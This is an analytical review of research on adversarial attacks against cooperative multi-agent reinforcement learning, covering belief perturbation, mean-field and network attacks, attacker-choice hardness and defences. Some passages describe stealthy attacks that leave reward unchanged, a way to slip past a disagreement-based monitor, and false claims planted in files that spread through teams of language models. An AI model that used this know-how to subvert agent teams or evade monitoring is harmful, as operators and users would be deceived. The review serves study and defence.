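If someone disturbs the training and the agents fail to develop a code, the developer will see the poor scores and probably won't use the agents. An attack on agents that have passed every test and are already in use is more dangerous, but the experiments provide no direct evidence about it.

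Training under attack can also make agents more robust, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent with random noise or FGSM changes on every frame. It learned to play well again and then resisted FGSM attacks, including some larger than those it had trained on. They started with an agent that already played perfectly and used much smaller changes, so the same might not happen in Trade Comm. Still, training under attack may have left the third draft's agents worse at the game but harder to fool. One could check by attacking both these agents and normally trained ones at test time.

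Fujimoto and Pedersen also don't say in the drafts whether they still perturbed the agents' beliefs during evaluation, so it is unclear what the scores measure. If they did, a low score could mean that the agents had a good code but couldn't read their own beliefs. Otherwise, it means that the agents had learned a worse code.

The 5-item results hint at the second reading. With noise of 0.5, an agent that relied on its noisy belief alone would identify the partner's item about 79% of the time. A trade needs both players to be right, so it would succeed about 62% of the time. Yet most of these pairs reached the optimum. Either the evaluation used clean beliefs, or the agents had some other way to tell the items apart, such as the record of words sent or CAPI's calculations.

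### Five runs of one method

Using only a few seeds was normal for the field. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. They found no clear standard for the number of training runs. Most papers used few, which Gorsane and colleagues attributed to the amount of computing that runs require. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty.

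Five seeds are enough to show that a strong attack prevents agents from reaching the optimum, but too few to rank attacks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 unless the differences are very large. CAPI failed in 2 of 32 undisturbed runs on the 12-item game, or about 6%. At that rate, at least one of five runs would fail by chance 28% of the time, but all five would fail only about once in a million times.

CAPI is the only method using public beliefs that the drafts test, and more seeds would not show whether other learning methods have the same weakness. In the Atari experiments of *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, agents trained with two of the three algorithms seemed more resistant than those trained with the third. CAPI may be unusually fragile because it uses its beliefs to generate its own training targets, or unusually sturdy because it compares many candidates before it acts.

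In the earlier drafts, Fujimoto and Pedersen acknowledge that their evidence is limited, calling it "only a toy experiment". They removed both this remark and the list of future work from the third draft, although its game is still a toy and its outline still mentions the list. The second and third drafts are both marked as preliminary and not to be cited without permission, so these inconsistencies may only mean that the paper was unfinished.

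## The authors' recommendations and what later research found, 2022 to 2026

The first two drafts of *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* end with three recommendations. First, Fujimoto and Pedersen wanted experiments on the attacks they had described but not tested, which target mean-field averages and social dilemmas. These experiments would use other learning methods, more realistic environments and an adversary that tries to avoid detection. Second, they wanted a formal theory of optimal attacks, which would show how much experience an attacker needs if it also has to stay unnoticed. Third, they wanted defences and suggested three ideas for them.

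The most familiar defense is adversarial training, and another is to find structures that resist attack by design. Fujimoto and Pedersen point to *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (2021) by Tu and colleagues, in which agents share learned representations. In that work, an attack does less damage when more benign agents take part. Whether adding benign agents helps depends on how agents combine the information they receive. In the toy version of the consensus attack by Figura and colleagues, the gap between the honest agents' number and the attacker's would shrink by only 1% a round with 99 honest agents, instead of 20% with four, but it would still close.

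Their remaining idea is to check whether agents' beliefs follow a framework of "knowledge-based obligation", in which an agent's obligations depend on what it knows. For example, a lifeguard has to rescue a swimmer only once she knows he is in trouble. Fujimoto and Pedersen hope such a framework would help agents anticipate each other's actions, but they don't explain how it would stop an attack. If an attacker makes the lifeguard believe the swimmer is fine, she does nothing and breaks no obligation.

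Fujimoto and Pedersen also concede that research like theirs can give attackers harmful tools, but they argue that acknowledging the attacks will help people limit the damage.

Researchers have since worked on all three recommendations, but apparently not in response to this paper. The later studies of mean-field learning and shared perception described below do not cite it, and neither does Fujimoto's 2022 paper on a related problem.

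### Does the average spread the damage?

Zhou and Liu (2022), in *RoMFAC*, attacked agents trained with Yang and colleagues' mean-field method. They used two games, a battle between two armies of 64 and a hunt in which 32 predators chase 64 prey. After training, an attacker with white-box access shifted each number in an agent's observation by at most 0.075. The mean-field army won 66% of its battles without an attack, 24% when the attack hit 16 of its soldiers, and none when it hit 32. Under attack, the soldiers struck at empty squares, and the predators scattered instead of surrounding their prey.

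So mean-field teams can be fragile, but it doesn't follow that the damage passes through the average. The attack spoils the observations of particular agents, and those agents then play badly whether or not they mislead anyone else. There is a route by which the harm could spread, since each agent takes its neighbours' mean action as an input and the bad moves become part of that mean. If this mattered much, the first few attacked predators should cost the team more per head than the last few, because more healthy predators would be left to mislead. The average scores that Zhou and Liu report show no such pattern. The last column here is calculated from them:

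| Predators attacked | Average team reward | Loss per attacked predator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,674 | – |
| 8 | 3,012 | 83 |
| 16 | 2,356 | 82 |
| 32 | 1,089 | 81 |

The loss is almost exactly proportional to the number of predators attacked, but scores varied by several hundred points, enough to hide a small spillover.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which agents would do the most harm if an attacker took them over. In their main tests, the attacker gains full control of a few agents in a finished system and trains them to do as much harm as possible. They used a battle game, a taxi game and a rule-based simulation, with 50 to 400 agents. Their methods for choosing the agents did more damage than five alternatives in 17 of 18 tasks. When the attacker took over 18 of 144 soldiers in the battle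 game, the team's average reward was 505 with the best of their methods, compared with 731 when the soldiers were chosen at random. The soldiers who met the enemy most often and the taxis near the busy centre of the map mattered most.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much one hostile agent harms its teammates. In the battle game, the harm fell mainly on soldiers in the same row. In the taxi game, it fell on taxis that the hostile one kept out of the centre. This harm doesn't have to come through the average, since a blocked taxi loses money even if it ignores every average. The estimates also come from a learned value function, not from an experiment that separates causes. A direct test of Fujimoto and Pedersen's mean-field attack would leave every agent working normally and falsify only the average they receive. Neither study's main experiments do this, so the attack remains a conjecture.

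Li and colleagues respond more specifically than Fujimoto and Pedersen did to the worry that such research could help attackers. They say their method needs recordings of the system in operation, which defenders can get more easily than attackers.

### Tipping a network towards defection

*Steering cooperation* (Takemoto, 2024), a study of games on networks, is the closest test of the social-dilemma idea. It simulated 1,000 players, each linked to about eight others. Each player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector facing a cooperator gets $b$, which lies between 1 and 2, and everyone else gets 0. Players then tend to copy neighbours who earned more. Each link has a weight, initially 1, that determines how much its game counts towards a player's payoff. The attacker can change each weight by at most $\varepsilon$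 at every step.

Small changes to the weights were enough to switch most of the population between cooperation and defection. In a random network with $b = 1.1$, nearly everyone cooperated without an attack, but only about 10% did when the attacker could change each weight by 0.1. With $b = 1.25$, changes of up to 0.15 instead raised the share of cooperators from about 20% to nearly 100%. Some other networks were harder to push towards defection. In a network with a few highly connected hubs and $b = 1.5$, it took changes of 0.2 to reduce cooperation from about 90% to 5%.

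Takemoto also tested random changes of the same size, a control that the trading-game experiments lacked. The random changes did not promote cooperation in any of the three network models and did little to suppress it, so the direction of the changes mattered in this study.

This supports the general idea that small, well-chosen changes can make cooperation collapse, but it does not test the attack Fujimoto and Pedersen sketched, in which agents come to see their partners as defectors. Takemoto's players don't learn policies or form beliefs about each other. They copy successful players, and the attack changes what counts as success. The change to each link is small, but the attacker may adjust thousands of links at every step. The operator of a social network could do that by changing whose posts people see, as Takemoto suggests, but an outsider would find it much harder.

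### When agents see different things

No later study among these tests an attack on public beliefs of the kind used in the trading game. The closest, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025), altered the observations of trained agents so that teammates saw the world differently from each other. For instance, two agents trying to catch a moving target together may each see it in a different place. The attackers had no access to the agents' policies, actions or rewards.

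They tested this on 22 tasks, in which agents gathered food, moved shelves in a warehouse or fought in StarCraft. Creating disagreement often did as much damage as an attack that requires more information because it first learns to imitate the victims. In two of the StarCraft tasks, creating disagreement did nearly as much damage as a white-box attack. Returns fell fastest in the food-gathering tasks where all agents must act on the same item at once, as expected if the attack works by breaking coordination.

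The experiment doesn't fully separate disagreement from error, because an agent that sees a target in the wrong place would often fail alone too. One could give every agent the same false picture, with changes of the same size, and see whether the team does better. If it did, disagreement itself would be harming the team. The result would also be relevant to the belief attack, where two agents with mismatched copies of the belief can misread each other's messages.

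These results weaken the assumption that attackers will lack data. One version of the attack worked with observations from only 1,000 steps of play. Another used no observations, although in three StarCraft tasks it did little better than random noise. Even when a team still finished its task, the attack could delay it seriously. In one food-gathering task, the largest changes made episodes almost four times as long.

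Agents can also disagree without an attacker. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) treat a gap between the total rewards that teammates predict as a warning sign. Agents that share a reward should predict roughly the same total from the same situation, so if one predicts 100 and the other 20, at least one prediction is wrong. In most of the set-ups they tried across four environments, starting states with such a gap exposed more failures than states chosen at random or by a genetic algorithm.

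A monitor might use the same gap to detect an attack, though Gross and colleagues intended it for testing before deployment. The monitor would miss an attacker who gives all the agents the same false belief, because their expectations would then agree.

### Theory: easy attacks, hard choices

Fujimoto and Pedersen asked for guarantees about optimal attacks under constraints that keep the attacker hidden. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provided them for attacks on a single victim. The attacker can alter the environment's state or the victim's observation, action or reward, but only in ways that would not raise suspicion. If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment, so finding the best attack becomes an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Standard methods solve it in time that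 grows polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy.

Defence is harder because the victim needs a policy that does well against the best attack on that policy. McMahan and colleagues proved that finding one is NP-hard in general if the attacker can alter observations, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Many cases can be solved efficiently if the attacker cannot alter observations.

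A team adds the problem of whom to attack. Li and colleagues proved in their 2026 paper that choosing the worst set of agents is itself NP-hard. Their proof turns a known hard problem, maximum coverage, into an attack. Suppose each agent keeps some services running, and a service fails if the attacker takes over any agent that supports it:

- Agent A supports services 1, 2, 3 and 4.
- Agent B supports services 1, 2 and 5.
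- Agent C supports services 3, 4 and 6.

An attacker who can take only one agent does the most damage by taking A. With two, the best choice is B and C, which together bring down all six services, while A and either of the others bring down five. Ranking agents by individual importance therefore picks the wrong pair. With three agents, an attacker can check every pair, but there are more than $10^{22}$ ways to pick 18 soldiers from 144, which is too many to check.

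This hardness offers little protection, because Li and colleagues' approximate methods already did well, and a defender who wants to know the worst case has to solve the same problem as the attacker.

Zhou and Liu proved that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when an attacker alters the agents' observations as harmfully as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Without an attacker, the games they study always have at least one. Under attack, there is therefore no guarantee of a stable point for training to reach.

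They also proved that the harm from attacking one agent is at most a constant times the largest change the attack can cause in its action probabilities. That sounds reassuring, but the constant is

$$\zeta = 2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, a common choice, $\zeta$ is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$. An agent's value can never change by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ anyway. The bound therefore adds information only if the attack shifts the action probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

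Teams that learn under safety rules, such as limits on collisions, are also vulnerable to hidden attacks. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) found that shared rules can become a weak point, because agents that rely on each other to follow them are more predictable. Their white-box attack caused more safety violations than earlier methods while the team's reward stayed about the same, so an operator who watched only the reward would not notice the attack. They also proved an upper limit on the extra violations, which grows in proportion to the size of the attack's changes and with the square of the number of compromised agents. The actual harm may grow more slowly than this limit.

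### Defences

Zhou and Liu's defence is a form of adversarial training. Alongside the usual aim of earning reward, each agent learns to keep choosing the same action when someone alters its observation. It minimises

$$-J(\theta) + \mu \max_{\hat s}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(z \mid \hat s, \bar a)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\hat s$ is an altered observation within the permitted limit, $\bar a$ is the neighbours' mean action, and $z$ is the action that the agent ranks highest given the true observation. The penalty in brackets is 0.11 if the worst alteration leaves $z$ with a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it lowers that probability to 0.1. The weight $\mu$ stays at zero until ordinary training has settled, then rises to its maximum three times, returning to zero in between.

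With all 64 soldiers under attack, the army trained this way won 90% of its battles, while the ordinary mean-field army won none. Agents for which $\mu$ climbed only once won 26%, so the repetition mattered. Without an attack, the army trained with repeated climbs won every battle, compared with 66% for ordinary training.

But the penalty doesn't change the mean action $\bar a$, so agents train with false observations and a true average. The results therefore provide little evidence of how agents would cope with the mean-field attack that Fujimoto and Pedersen had in mind.

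There is good reason to doubt that one kind of protection carries over to another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on robotic hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids, testing 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. They measured robustness (how well a team does during a disturbance) separately from resilience (how well it does afterwards, starting from the disturbed state).

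Teams that cooperated better also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this correlation weakened as disturbances grew stronger. Robustness to one type of disturbance did not imply robustness to others. Teams that withstood disturbances to their actions could fail under disturbances to their observations, and teams that withstood small disturbances to every agent could fail after a large disturbance to one agent. Agents trained against altered observations may therefore still be vulnerable to altered beliefs or averages.

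Much of the improvement came from ordinary training choices. Choosing the best settings for each task raised robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average, and cooperation without disturbances by 53%. The same settings also raised robustness by 66% in agents that already used a special method for robust training. Li and colleagues chose the settings using these same three measures, so some of the gain may reflect lucky runs. Still, a new defence should have to outperform a well-tuned ordinary team, because otherwise its apparent benefit may come from better settings.

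All these defences assume a fixed team. In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) considered agents that must cooperate with partners they have never met, as when power plants run by different organisations need to coordinate. Research on this problem had almost always assumed that every partner wants to help. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that developers should train and evaluate these agents with partners that may include adversaries, and should specify how often adversaries join, how varied they are and how the reward accounts for them.

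The short paper has no experiments, but it points out that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner who is merely unskilled. Average scores can hide the difference between the two. For example, a partner that fails at a random 10% of its tasks has the same success rate as one that fails at the 10% that matter most. An agent that learns to distrust every failure will abandon weak but honest partners, and one that forgives every failure is easy to exploit.

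### Security enters the cooperative AI programme

The agents in these studies are mostly small networks that take in lists of numbers, while much of what agents share in teams of language models is text. In the trading game, the attacker had to write to an agent's memory. Someone without that access could attack a team of language models by putting a false claim on a web page or in a file, which one model may take in and pass on to its teammates. Recomputing the correct belief from a public record is easy in a small game but rarely possible in open-ended conversation.

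The cooperative AI programme's 2021 workshop call had no heading for security, but the programme has since begun to address security threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists multi-agent security as one of seven factors that can lead groups of AI agents to fail.
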